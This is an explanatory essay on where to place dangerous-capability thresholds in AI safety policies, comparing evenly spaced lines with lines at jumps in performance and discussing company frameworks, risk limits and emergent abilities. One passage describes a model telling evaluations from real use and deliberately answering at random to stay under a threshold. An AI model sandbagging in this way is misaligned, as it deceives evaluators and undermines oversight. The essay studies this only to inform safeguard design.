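# How to set dangerous-capability thresholds for AI evaluations at discontinuities in performance

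## What a dangerous-capability threshold is and what counts as a jump

A dangerous-capability threshold is a stated level of AI model ability that triggers extra safeguards, further tests or limits on release. Developers of the most advanced models set these thresholds in safety policies, which they publish and revise. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 (Anthropic, 2026), and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, followed with its Preparedness Framework that December. At a 2024 summit in South Korea, 16 companies committed to setting thresholds for severe risk. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve company policies it compared. The main companies track models' ability to help with biological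 weapons, attack computer systems and automate AI research.

A developer could set dangerous-capability thresholds at equal steps on a scale of ability, such as 25, 50 and 75 per cent on a test, or at points where performance or risk rises abruptly. To compare these options, we need to know what a threshold does and what counts as a jump.

### From test result to safeguard

Developers cannot directly observe a model's capacity for harm, so they use indicators, which are measurable test results that stand in for the capability or risk of concern. OpenAI's handling of its model Astra in the summer of 2026 is an unusually well documented example of how a developer goes from an indicator to a safeguard.

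OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical, with stricter duties at Critical. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out that its model Astra was at the Critical level for cybersecurity, based on expert assessments and a few days of internal evaluations. Without waiting to confirm that Astra had reached that level, it paused any internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security controls.

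OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes further testing. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen these published flaws in training, so it built a second set from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra did far better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and in the process found and used two zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws previously unknown to the software's maker). In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying machine. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to go from an ordinary user's rights to full control.

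On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. This required stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. The company added monitoring that can stop unauthorised actions, and at first restricted the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers.

The definition of Critical does not mention a score of 100 per cent. OpenAI had to judge from the results whether Astra met the description, and a different team might have reached a different conclusion. A perfect score is also a poor guide to where to set a threshold, because the test has no harder items that could distinguish Astra from an even stronger model.

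### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A capability threshold concerns what a model can do. A risk threshold is a stated limit on the likelihood and severity of harm, whatever capability produces it. Older industries use risk thresholds routinely, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives several examples. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. An AI equivalent might limit how much a given model may raise the probability that cybercriminals cause a given amount of economic damage.

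AI policy so far has more figures for the severity of harm than for its likelihood. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. California's law on advanced AI, SB-53, sets the level at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than a billion dollars of damage. Neither definition sets a limit on how probable such an event may become, so each gives only the severity half of a risk threshold.

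Koessler and colleagues regard risk thresholds as the more principled instrument, because they state directly how much risk is too much. Their difficulty is practical. Estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable, and a company that has to stay under a number has an incentive to produce low estimates. Capabilities are easier to test. The paper therefore assigns the two instruments different jobs:

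1. A company or regulator states the level of risk it will accept.
2. Analysts build a risk model, which maps the pathways from a model's abilities to harm.
3. From the risk model they work out the ability at which harm would exceed the limit, and the safeguards that would bring it back under.
4. That ability becomes the capability threshold, and the company makes its decisions mainly by testing for it.

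Koessler and colleagues want the risk threshold to inform the capability threshold without determining it, at least until risk estimates improve. They would use compute thresholds, which are based on the amount of computation used in training, only as a first filter for models that merit a closer look. The EU's AI Act has one at 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations.

If this is right, a jump in test scores cannot justify a threshold by itself. The threshold belongs where estimated harm crosses a limit, whether scores are rising steeply or gently at that point. Analysts can use a jump to decide where to look, but they still need to explain how the new ability could lead to someone getting hurt.

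### Response curves, jumps and trend breaks

Looking for a jump means plotting test performance or estimated harm against another variable, which gives a response curve. The horizontal axis might be model generation, task difficulty (such as the number of steps in an attack), the amount of computing used for training or for an attempt at the task, or a score for general capability. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026) favours a capability score, and proposes that developers agree on successive thresholds based on perplexity alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text (Anews, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). It varies continuously, so the scale alone offers no obvious place to set a threshold.

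The choice of axis can create a jump or remove one. Suppose a developer gives the same test to five successive models, with these invented results:

| Model generation | Capability score | Tasks solved | Gain on previous generation | Gain per point of capability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10% | – | – |
| 2 | 105 | 15% | 5 points | 1 point |
| 3 | 110 | 20% | 5 points | 1 point |
| 4 | 135 | 45% | 25 points | 1 point |
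| 5 | 140 | 50% | 5 points | 1 point |

The curve jumps between the third and fourth models when performance is plotted against model generation, but it is a straight line when plotted against capability score. The jump appears because the fourth model was a much larger advance than the others. A threshold at 30 per cent would separate these models cleanly, but nothing in the data suggests that ability changes abruptly around that point. A model with a capability score of 120 would probably reach about 30 per cent, but the developer never built one. Anyone who claims that performance jumped should therefore state the variable it was plotted against.

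Once the axis is fixed, a jump, or discontinuity, is an abrupt change in the level of a response curve between neighbouring points that is too large for the surrounding slope to explain. In the table, the surrounding slope is 5 points per generation, so the 25-point rise is clearly a jump. A trend break is a change in the slope of a curve over time, with or without a jump in its level. If the five models had solved 10, 15, 20, 30 and 40 per cent of the tasks, the pace would have doubled after the third model without a jump. The two are hard to tell apart early on, because one surprisingly high result may be an isolated jump or the start of a faster climb, and only later results can settle which. Trend breaks matter most for thresholds on automated AI research, where the worry is the speed of progress.

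Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27 per cent in August 2025 on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the solver breaks into a prepared system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 per cent that November. The 49-point gain in three months is striking, but two results give no surrounding trend to compare it with, so under the definition above they suggest a jump without establishing one. OpenAI did not treat the result as crossing its High threshold. It began planning as though each new model could reach High, and first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026.

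A jump in risk is an abrupt rise in expected harm, which can happen even while scores climb smoothly. Suppose a weapon takes ten steps to make, and a novice can do none of them unaided. A model that helps with nine steps still leaves him without a usable weapon, but a small further improvement that supplies the tenth lets him make one. The risk depends on uplift, the improvement a model gives a person on a harmful task compared with the tools they would otherwise have. For the same reason, a score can jump while risk barely changes. Google DeepMind reasons in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) that releasing its own model probably adds little risk if other publicly available models are similarly capable and have few protections.

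Jumps also threaten the margins that developers leave between testing and danger. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" to flag that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. Such a margin works only if the model's capabilities do not jump past it before that assessment. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it could not confidently predict, with its techniques, how much margin its tests provided. It judged the danger minimal for the time being because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale.

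### How three companies word their thresholds

All three companies have revised their frameworks since 2024, and none of the wording is settled. The version of OpenAI's framework that sets out the definitions applied to Astra dates from April 2025. In August 2026 the company said that it was rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), because models were approaching or reaching the critical levels in it. In outline, its thresholds for biology and cybersecurity are these:

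| Level | Biology and chemistry | Cybersecurity | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Gives a novice meaningful help, relative to the tools of 2021, in creating a known threat | Automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automates finding and exploiting operationally relevant flaws | Security controls, and safeguards against misuse before external release |
| Critical | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the full production cycle of a biological threat without human intervention | Develops working zero-day attacks of all severity levels on many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone | Safeguards during development too, and a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate ones |

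OpenAI uses High for abilities that significantly increase existing risks and reserves Critical for a "qualitatively new threat vector" with no ready precedent. OpenAI is in effect assuming a jump in risk between the levels, but test scores may or may not jump at the same point.

For each danger, Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, then defines a "critical capability level" as the minimal set of abilities a model would need to follow one. In the September 2025 version of its framework, which Anterola and colleagues reproduce, the cyber level requires enough uplift with high-impact attacks to produce "additional expected harm at severe scale". Version 3.1, published in April 2026, adds lower "tracked capability levels" for significant risks that may appear before the critical level. These cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, AI research,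 and misalignment, but so far not cyber.

Anterola and colleagues classify Google DeepMind's cyber threshold as based on outcomes and OpenAI's as based on abilities, so a model could reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold.

Version 3.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 29 April 2026. Two months earlier, version 3.0 dropped the cyber category, which version 2.2 had left undefined. The company has had no cyber threshold since then, and the change notes for versions 3.1 and 3.2 do not mention restoring it. Version 2.1 added a threshold for abilities that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic's notes for versions 2.1 to 3.2 do not specify a test result that would show a model had crossed a biological threshold. If a threshold is worded only as a level of help, the company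 has to decide after testing whether the results meet it.

### What makes a threshold usable

A usable threshold has to make clear what ability it refers to. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the forum site GreaterWrong, calls OpenAI's High level for cybersecurity vague. It objects to the word "automating" because a model might make human attackers far more effective well before it automates their work. Read literally, the High level would not cover that model.

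A threshold also needs a threat to justify it. OpenAI tracks a capability only if there is a plausible causal path to severe harm and tests can follow the capability closely. The harm must be new relative to existing tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Without such an argument, even a precise threshold is hard to defend to a developer who finds it inconvenient.

Finally, experts who see the same results should be able to agree on whether a model has crossed the threshold. Current practice is weakest on this point. Anterola and colleagues point out that companies often rely on internal, proprietary tests, so outsiders cannot check their conclusions, and that a company with a weak or unverifiable trigger puts pressure on its rivals to match it. They propose a common minimum with a shared measurement procedure. Even so, access to the results may not be enough for experts to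 agree. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of its thresholds for AI research, but conceded that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessment than it would like.

These requirements conflict. A score on a named test is easy to read but may have little to do with harm, while a description of harm addresses the right subject but leaves room for argument over its wording. For example, the definition of Critical refers to zero-day attacks on "many" hardened critical systems. The expert-led tests that OpenAI described on 1 September involved a browser and an operating system, so an outside expert could accept all the results and still question whether two systems count as "many".

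## Equal steps or observed jumps: which lines are easier to defend

A numerical threshold avoids arguments over words like "many", but someone has to justify the number. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, put 98 statements to 166 specialists from government, business, academia and civil society. Most agreed that thresholds should be justified, future-proof and open to outside verification, but they did not agree on how to justify a particular threshold or how many tiers there should be. The questionnaire offered nine possible justifications, including threat models, expert opinion and cost-benefit analysis. It did not include equal spacing or observed jumps, so the survey does not show which of the two is better.

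### The case for equal steps

A regulator can set equal steps without any data, announcing lines at 25, 50 and 75 per cent before anyone has trained a model that scores above 10. If a company later builds a model that scores 52, it cannot plausibly argue that the line was meant to be at 55. Koessler and colleagues consider such advance commitment important because companies have strong incentives to decide in hindsight that a risk was acceptable.

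Equal steps also cover the whole scale. If nobody knows where danger rises sharply, a line every 25 points at least ensures that no model improves by more than 25 points without reaching one.

The first of these advantages has little to do with spacing. A regulator could publish lines at 31 and 81 just as early, and they would be just as hard to move. Equal spacing also leaves a good deal of discretion, since someone still has to choose the test, the scoring and the number of lines. It gives no reason to prefer four bands to five, but a model that scores 78 is in the top band with four and drops out of it with five, when the lines fall at 20, 40, 60 and 80.

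### The case for jumps

If performance or harm rises abruptly at some point, models on either side of it differ in a way that matters, and a developer can cite that difference to explain why safeguards start there. For cyber attacks, Anterola and colleagues propose one threshold at each "regime transition", beginning with the first complete success on a simulated attack. They consider the boundary between no successes and some harder to dispute than a success rate such as 5 per cent, because anyone who picks 5 has to explain why they didn't pick 4 or 6.

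A jump in scores can also leave a range around the line where no model scores. In the earlier example of five models, none scored between 20 and 45 per cent, so nobody would have to defend a line at 30 over one at 35. By contrast, a model landed right beside a round-number line in Anthropic's trials of how much its models helped people write biological protocols. Anthropic had registered a twofold improvement in advance as the level of concern, and Claude Opus 4.5 produced a 1.97-fold one. The shortfall of 0.03 may well be noise, since Anterola and colleagues point out that such estimates came from small samples without confidence intervals.

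However, a later model could score 33, within the empty stretch, and the choice between 30 and 35 would then matter. The argument also applies only when test scores jump. If harm jumps at a particular score, there is no reason to expect fewer models near that score than elsewhere.

### A worked example

Suppose a test runs from 0 to 100, and analysts know the expected yearly harm from releasing a model at each score. (They never know this in practice, and the numbers are invented.) Harm rises evenly from 1 to 5 units as the score goes from 0 to 62. At 62 it jumps to 40, and it then rises evenly to 50 at a score of 100. Writing *s* for the score:

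- below 62, harm = 1 + 4*s*/62
- from 62 upwards, harm = 40 + 10(*s* − 62)/38

The table compares equal-interval lines at 25, 50 and 75 with a single line at the jump.

| Line | Harm one point below the line | Harm one point above the line |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| 50 | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| 62 | 4.9 | 40.3 |
| 75 | 43.2 | 43.7 |

Each equal-interval line separates models that are almost equally harmful. Yet models that score 60 and 65 fall in the same band and get the same safeguards, although their expected harms are 4.9 and 40.8. If the regulator designs the safeguards for the first model, they will be far too weak for the second. If it designs them for the second, every developer with a model scoring between 50 and 62 will pay for protection against a danger that its model does not pose. The line at 62 avoids this problem because every model below it has an expected harm of at most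 5 and every model above it has an expected harm of at least 40.

The jump does make testing errors more serious. Suppose a model with a true score of 51 scores 49 on a test. The safeguards that start at 50 won't apply to it, but its harm is only about 0.1 units higher than the test indicates. If a model with a true score of 63 scores 61, the developer treats a harm of 40.3 as though it were 4.9. A cautious developer would therefore start safeguards somewhat below 62, by an amount that depends on the test's precision. The developer would then have to defend choosing 58 over 57, for example, which is part of the problem the jump was supposed to remove.

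### Where a harm limit puts the line

Nothing in the example so far shows that a harm of 40 is too much, or that a harm of 5 is acceptable. That depends on the harm limit, which Koessler and colleagues would have the regulator set first. Here are three possibilities:

| Harm limit | Calculation | Line |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 + 4*s*/62 = 3 | 31 |
| 10 | Harm passes 10 during the jump from 5 to 40 | 62 |
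| 45 | 40 + 10(*s* − 62)/38 = 45 | 81 |

Placing the line at the jump is right only if the limit is between 5 and 40. If the limit is 3, a line at 62 is too lenient, because models that score between 31 and 62 exceed the limit without crossing the line. If the limit is 45, the same line is too strict, because developers have to protect models that score between 62 and 81 even though they are within the limit.

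When the limit does fall inside the jump, the line is unusually easy to defend, because regulators with very different limits would draw it in the same place. A regulator who would tolerate a harm of 6 and one who would tolerate 35 would both put the line at 62.

Large errors in the harm estimates may also leave the line where it is. Suppose the analysts have the shape of the curve right but every estimate is wrong by the same factor. With a limit of 10, the line stays at 62 as long as true harm is between a quarter and twice the estimate. With a limit of 3, the line moves to about 8 if true harm is double the estimate and to 62 if it is half. Since risk estimates are so unreliable, this is probably the best argument for taking jumps seriously.

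A regulator may want more than one limit. Koessler and colleagues report that many industries use two. Risks above the upper limit are unacceptable. Between the limits, the operator has to keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. In the example, limits of 3 and 10 give lines at 31 and 62. Limits of 10 and 30 both give 62, so no model could land in the middle tier, and rules written for it would never apply. In *Risk Tiers*, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) recommend basing the number of tiers and their cut-offs on society's tolerance for risk and on the sources of each risk. That advice fits the example, where the curve determines how many tiers are worth having.

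Companies seldom provide the limit that this method needs. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores OpenAI at 16 per cent for setting a risk tolerance. It gives partial credit for OpenAI's definition of severe harm, but finds no explicit link between that definition and the company's capability thresholds. Koessler and colleagues warn that without such a link, a company may unintentionally accept more risk from one capability than from another. Placing every line at a jump would not prevent this. If harm jumped from 5 to 40 for cyber attacks and from 0.1 to 0.5 for some other danger, both jumps would get a line.

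The harm curve can also move. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) criticises capability thresholds for often neglecting outside factors, such as the threat landscape, that affect how much harm a given ability causes. If defenders fix the weaknesses that a model scoring 62 can exploit, the jump might move to 70. The regulator would then have to keep revising the line or accept that it no longer marks the danger.

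### What happens when the scale changes

Test designers can number a scale in many ways. Suppose the designers of this test replace each score *x* with *x*²/100. Scores of 0 and 100 stay the same, and every model keeps its rank. The lines at 25, 50 and 75 on the new scale correspond to old scores of 50, 70.7 and 86.6. The next table shows how the change affects four models.

| Model | Harm | Old score | Equal-interval lines crossed, old scale | New score | Equal-interval lines crossed, new scale | Side of the jump, both scales |
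|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.9 | 30 | 1 | 9 | 0 | Below |
| B | 4.9 | 60 | 2 | 36 | 1 | Below |
| C | 40.8 | 65 | 2 | 42.25 | 1 | Above |
| D | 44.7 | 80 | 3 | 64 | 2 | Above |

All four models drop a band, although none of them has changed. The jump is now at 38.4 instead of 62, but it still falls between B and C.

A line remains valid after relabelling if the regulator converts it to the new scale. The old line at 50 would become a line at 25 and separate exactly the same models. But the converted lines would be at 6.25, 25 and 56.25, which are not evenly spaced. If even spacing was the only reason for the original lines, that reason no longer applies.

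The difference depends on two types of scale in a classification that the psychologist S. S. Stevens published in 1946. On an ordinal scale, only the order has meaning. Finishing positions in a race are ordinal, because the runner in second place may be one second behind the winner or a whole minute. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, equal differences represent equal amounts. Squaring the scores keeps their order but makes equal differences unequal. The spacing of equal-interval lines therefore has meaning only on an interval scale, while the position of a jump requires only an ordinal one.

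It is doubtful whether AI test scores form an interval scale. *Position* (2025), a paper on the assumptions behind AI evaluations, points out that averaging correct answers treats every question as equally informative about capability. Five points gained on the easiest questions count the same as five gained on the hardest.

Researchers can instead fit a capability scale to results from many tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) does this by assuming an S-shaped relationship between capability and score:

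score = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*α*(*C* − *D*)</sup>)

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the difficulty of the test, and *α* controls how steeply scores rise. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. Under this formula, going from 80 to 90 per cent takes exactly twice as much extra capability as going from 50 to 60. Evenly spaced scores therefore correspond to unevenly spaced capabilities, so a regulator who wants equal steps has to decide whether to space the scores or the capabilities evenly.

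Researchers disagree about whether the fitted scale is the correct one. According to *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), some think such scales support meaningful comparisons, for example that one student's odds of answering a class of questions correctly are twice another's. Others reply that any relabelling that keeps the order gives an equally valid model of the data, so the usual scale is only a convenient choice. If the first group is right, equal steps on a fitted scale are meaningful because each step multiplies the odds of solving a given task by the same factor. The harm from each step could still be quite different.

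An arbitrary origin and unit do no harm to a capability scale, because equal steps stay equal when either changes. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which fits its own capability scale to adjust AI prices for quality, acknowledges that the scale's origin and unit are arbitrary. Celsius also has an arbitrary origin and unit, and converting to Fahrenheit changes both but keeps evenly spaced temperatures evenly spaced. Equal steps become unequal only when a change stretches some parts of a scale more than others.

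A jump may not survive a switch to a different set of tests either, because it stays between the same two models only if the new scale keeps them in the same order. *Messier* (2026) ranks models by ability using its own collection of test results and compares the ranking with an established index from Epoch AI, a research organisation. Across 74 models, the rank correlation is 0.84, where 1 would mean identical order. The rankings agree closely, but some models change places, and a model just below a jump on one scale could be above it on the other.

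### Why the steepest point is not a substitute

When a curve has no jump, putting the line where the curve is steepest loses the main advantage of using a jump, because the steepest point depends on the scale used for the scores. Let *t* be the score divided by 100, and suppose that harm follows the smooth curve 100(3*t*² − 2*t*³), which is steepest at a score of 50. Now square the scores as before and write *u* for *t*². Each model's harm is the same, but the formula becomes 100(3*u* − 2*u*√*u*). Its slope, 100(3 − 3√*u*), is greatest at *u* = 0, so the steepest point has moved from the middle of the scale to the bottom.

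Slope measures harm gained per point of score, so it rises wherever a new scale combines more of the old points into each new one, even though no model has become more dangerous. A true discontinuity occurs at a single score, so harm still jumps from 5 to 40 there on any continuous scale that keeps the scores in the same order.

In practice, developers test only a handful of models and never see the whole curve. If the models nearest the supposed jump score 60 and 65, someone could devise a scale that puts them 300 points apart, which would make the rise in harm look gradual. The new scale would not change the 36-unit difference in harm between the two models, or the fact that the rise happens somewhere between them. But two points are not enough evidence to tell whether harm really jumps or only climbs quickly through models that nobody has built. A risk model can help if it identifies a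 missing step, like the tenth one in the earlier weapon example.

### How published proposals justify round numbers

Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, offer some of the most specific numbers in the literature. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, they would regard a model as an intolerable risk if it met any of these conditions at a relevant stage of an attack:

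- It raises an attacker's probability of success by at least 25 percentage points.
- It raises the accuracy or completeness of an attack plan, or a similar rating, by at least 25 points on a scale of 0 to 100.
- It takes a non-expert at least halfway to expert level, provided that this is a gain of at least 10 points.

They also propose a provisional line for models that might deceive their evaluators. A model would cross it by telling a test from real use at least 60 per cent of the time.

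Raman and colleagues give some explanation for each number. They want the line at a "substantial" increase in risk, which is larger than a merely detectable increase but leaves a margin of safety before the increase becomes severe. Their 25 points roughly match an earlier Anthropic warning line for accuracy. Ten per cent is their example of a change that testers might detect but need not consider significant. A model that guessed would tell a test from real use half the time, so they take 60 per cent to indicate a non-negligible ability.

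These reasons explain why the line should be above zero and below expert level, but they support 20 or 30 points about as well as 25. Raman and colleagues are fairly open about this, calling for "good, not perfect" thresholds because data are scarce and the possible harm is great. They also admit that a deceptive model could deliberately answer at random and stay at 50 per cent indefinitely, in which case no line above 50 would catch it.

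The figure of 25 is easier to defend for probability than for the quality of a plan. If the number of attempts and the deaths from each success stay the same, every extra 25 points of success probability adds the same expected harm, whatever the starting point. With one attempt every ten years and 1,000 deaths from each success, it would add an average of 25 deaths a year, which people may or may not find tolerable. Equal gains in a plan's completeness don't add equal harm. A plan that goes from 0 to 25 per cent complete is probably still useless, while one that goes from 70 to 95 may become usable. A regulator who treats the two gains as equal is assuming, without much reason, that completeness is an interval scale.

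Regulators have also used round numbers for training compute. The EU AI Act sets a line at 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites a reporting line at 10<sup>26</sup> in US Executive Order 14110, which the Trump administration rescinded in January 2025. The two lines are one step apart on a scale of powers of ten, but nine steps apart on a scale marked in equal units of 10<sup>25</sup>. Neither number marks a known jump in danger. This matters fairly little for a first filter, because a model flagged unnecessarily gets some extra scrutiny, whereas a mistaken line for halting development could cost a company a great deal.

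Some proposals use bands of harm rather than of test scores. Raman and colleagues suggest grading deaths as 0 to 10, 11 to 100 and so on, with each band about ten times as wide as the last. Deaths have a real zero and a fixed unit, so ten times as many means the same thing everywhere on the scale. But the bands do not determine which level is intolerable. In an illustration from Caputo and colleagues, an 85 per cent chance of relatively insignificant harm and a 1 per cent chance of serious harm are both acceptable, but chances of 95 and 5 per cent, respectively, are not. These cut-offs come from a judgement about how much risk of each kind of harm to tolerate.

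### Seeing the jump too late

The most serious problem with jumps is that nobody can observe one until a model has crossed it. Suppose a developer in the worked example has models that score up to 60. It has seen harm rise gently from 1 to 4.9 and has no reason to expect a jump at 62. Its next model scores 65, with a harm of 40.8, and no threshold has triggered safeguards. An equal-interval line at 50 would have required some safeguards by then.

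Defenders of jumps can reply that a late line is still useful because it binds later models and other developers. Anterola and colleagues describe two companies whose models both completed a simulated attack in April 2026, when only one company had a cyber threshold. They argue that a shared line would have required both to strengthen their safeguards. They published the proposal in July, so it could not have bound either company in April, but it could apply to the next developer whose model reaches that level.

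The strength of the reply depends partly on whether the first developer can withdraw its model. Raman and colleagues note that a company can withdraw or roll back a model it runs on its own servers, but cannot effectively recall one whose weights it has published. A late line can therefore still lead to safeguards on the model that revealed the jump if the company hosts it. If the weights are public, the harm continues whatever the regulator does, and the next developer can claim that its model adds little to a danger that already exists. Raman and colleagues reject that comparison as a "slippery slope", since each release would raise the baseline for the next. Once weights are public, a late line can bind anyone only if the regulator compares new models with a world in which the first was never released.

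Waiting for data also lets a company choose its threshold in hindsight, which advance commitment was meant to prevent. Real curves have several bends, and a company that has seen its results can pick one that its own model has not reached. A regulator can avoid this by fixing the harm limit in advance and setting the score threshold later. In the example, it could announce a harm limit of 10 before any model exists, and require a review at scores of 25, 50 and 75 while the shape of the curve is unknown. Once the models at 60 and 65 reveal the jump, the regulator sets the binding line between them. The company with the model at 65 may well object, but it cannot say that the regulator chose the harm limit with its model in mind.

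## Testing whether a jump in scores is real

A regulator who sets a binding threshold at a jump in scores needs evidence that the models themselves improved abruptly. Steady improvement can also produce a jump if the scoring gives no partial credit, if developers tested few models, if someone revised the test between models, or if the test mixes easy and hard tasks.

### How steady improvement can look abrupt

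Suppose a task has 32 steps and a model succeeds only if it completes all of them. If it completes each step with probability *p*, independently of the other steps, it completes the whole task with probability *p*<sup>32</sup>. The last column below shows a measure that gives partial credit.

| Reliability per step | Full success | Average steps completed before the first failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.08% | 4.0 |
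| 0.90 | 3.4% | 8.7 |
| 0.95 | 19.4% | 15.3 |
| 0.98 | 52.4% | 23.3 |
| 0.99 | 72.5% | 27.2 |

As the model's reliability at each step rises from 0.90 to 0.98, its rate of full success rises from 3 to 52 per cent. The curve has no discontinuity, but it is far steeper at high reliability. An extra percentage point of reliability adds about 0.03 points of full success at 0.80, 6.5 at 0.95 and 17 at 0.98.

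Testing with few attempts exaggerates the effect. In ten attempts, a model with a reliability of 0.90 has about a 71 per cent chance of scoring zero, while a model with a reliability of 0.98 will succeed about five times. At 0.80, testers would need roughly 1,260 attempts to expect one success.

The steps in a real task are seldom independent. Suppose a model's reliability per step is 0.98 in half of its attempts and 0.90 in the other half. The average is 0.94, which would give 14 per cent full success if every attempt had that reliability, but the true figure is 28 per cent. Testers should therefore measure reliability at each step directly rather than infer it from the full-success rate.

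In *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence*, Alpay and Alakkad (2026) calculate how much strict scoring delays apparent success. They assume that the error on one part of an answer shrinks in proportion to 1/*λ*<sup>*α*</sup>, where *λ* is the model's scale and *α* controls how quickly errors fall. Requiring all *k* parts to be right then multiplies the scale needed to reach a given pass mark by *k*<sup>1/*α*</sup>. For 32 parts, that is 32 times the scale if *α* is 1, and 1,024 times if *α* is 0.5. When they gave current language models problems with multi-part answers, the exact-match score stayed near zero until a single system crossed the threshold, while a graded measure rose smoothly.

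Testing too few models has a similar effect. If a developer tests two models with per-step reliabilities of 0.90 and 0.98, the score leaps 49 points between them. Adding a model at 0.95 splits that leap into rises of 16 and 33 points. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) warns that a smooth trend can look discontinuous when five data points span many orders of magnitude in scale. It cites later work that accurately predicted several capabilities earlier researchers had thought unpredictable.

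Changing a test between one model and the next can create a jump in scores. Suppose a test has 100 tasks, 20 of which have faulty checkers that reject correct answers. A model that can solve 60 per cent of the tasks scores 48. The designers then repair the checkers, and the next model, which can solve 70 per cent, scores 70. The published score rises by 22 points, 10 from greater ability and 12 from the repair. Running the older model on the repaired test would show this. The same precaution applies when the developer changes the software around the model.

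Mixed difficulty is harder to notice. If a test has many easy tasks, many very hard ones and few in between, a steadily improving model's score will level off once it can do the easy tasks, then rise quickly when it can do the hard ones. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), notes that scores on tasks of different difficulty can also move in opposite directions and cancel out. Suppose three successive models score 50, 60 and 70 per cent on the easy half of a test, and 20, 10 and 30 per cent on the hard half. Their overall scores are 35, 35 and 50 per cent, which looks like a sudden jump even though scores on the easy half rose by 10 points each time. Plotting each level of difficulty separately avoids this false impression.

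### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have argued about these effects since 2022, when Jason Wei and colleagues defined an emergent ability as one that is absent in smaller models, present in larger ones, and impossible to predict by extrapolating from the smaller ones. They listed 137 examples. A much-cited case from 2022 is adding three-digit numbers, which Berti and colleagues recount from work by Ganguli and colleagues. The middle column of the table gives the reported scores for models of three sizes, measured in parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The last column gives the accuracy per digit that would produce those scores if every answer had three digits and the model got each digit right or wrong independently.

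| Parameters | Sums correct | Implied accuracy per digit |
|---|---|---|
| 6 billion | 1% | 22% |
| 13 billion | 8% | 43% |
| 175 billion | 80% | 93% |

The jump from 8 to 80 per cent looks dramatic partly because the largest model is more than 13 times the size of the next. Per tenfold increase in parameters, the score on whole sums rises by about 21 points over the first interval and 64 over the second, so progress still seems to triple in speed. Accuracy per digit rises by about 64 points and then 44, so by that measure progress slows. The per-digit figures are calculated rather than measured, but they show that the published scores are compatible with steady learning.

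Wei and colleagues compared accuracy with a continuous measure of error and found that the error usually fell smoothly even where accuracy jumped. But on some tasks, including modular arithmetic and transliteration into the phonetic alphabet, scores jumped even with partial credit.

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo asked whether emergent abilities resulted from the way researchers measured performance. They rescored arithmetic by GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, by counting the tokens (short pieces of text) that would have to change to make an answer correct, and the improvement looked smooth. With more questions, even ordinary accuracy rose above chance in the smaller models. They also found that most apparent cases of emergence in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, came from multiple-choice or exact-match scoring, and they produced similar "emergence" in image-processing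 networks through their choice of measure.

Berti and colleagues think this explanation is overstated. If a model answers 2724 to 4237 + 5487, its answer differs from the correct 9724 by only one token but is wrong by 7,000. They also object to the criterion for counting a result as emergent, which required the range of scores to be 100 times the typical difference between neighbouring models. For four models scoring 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent, the range is only 8.5 times the typical difference, though most people would call the last step a jump.

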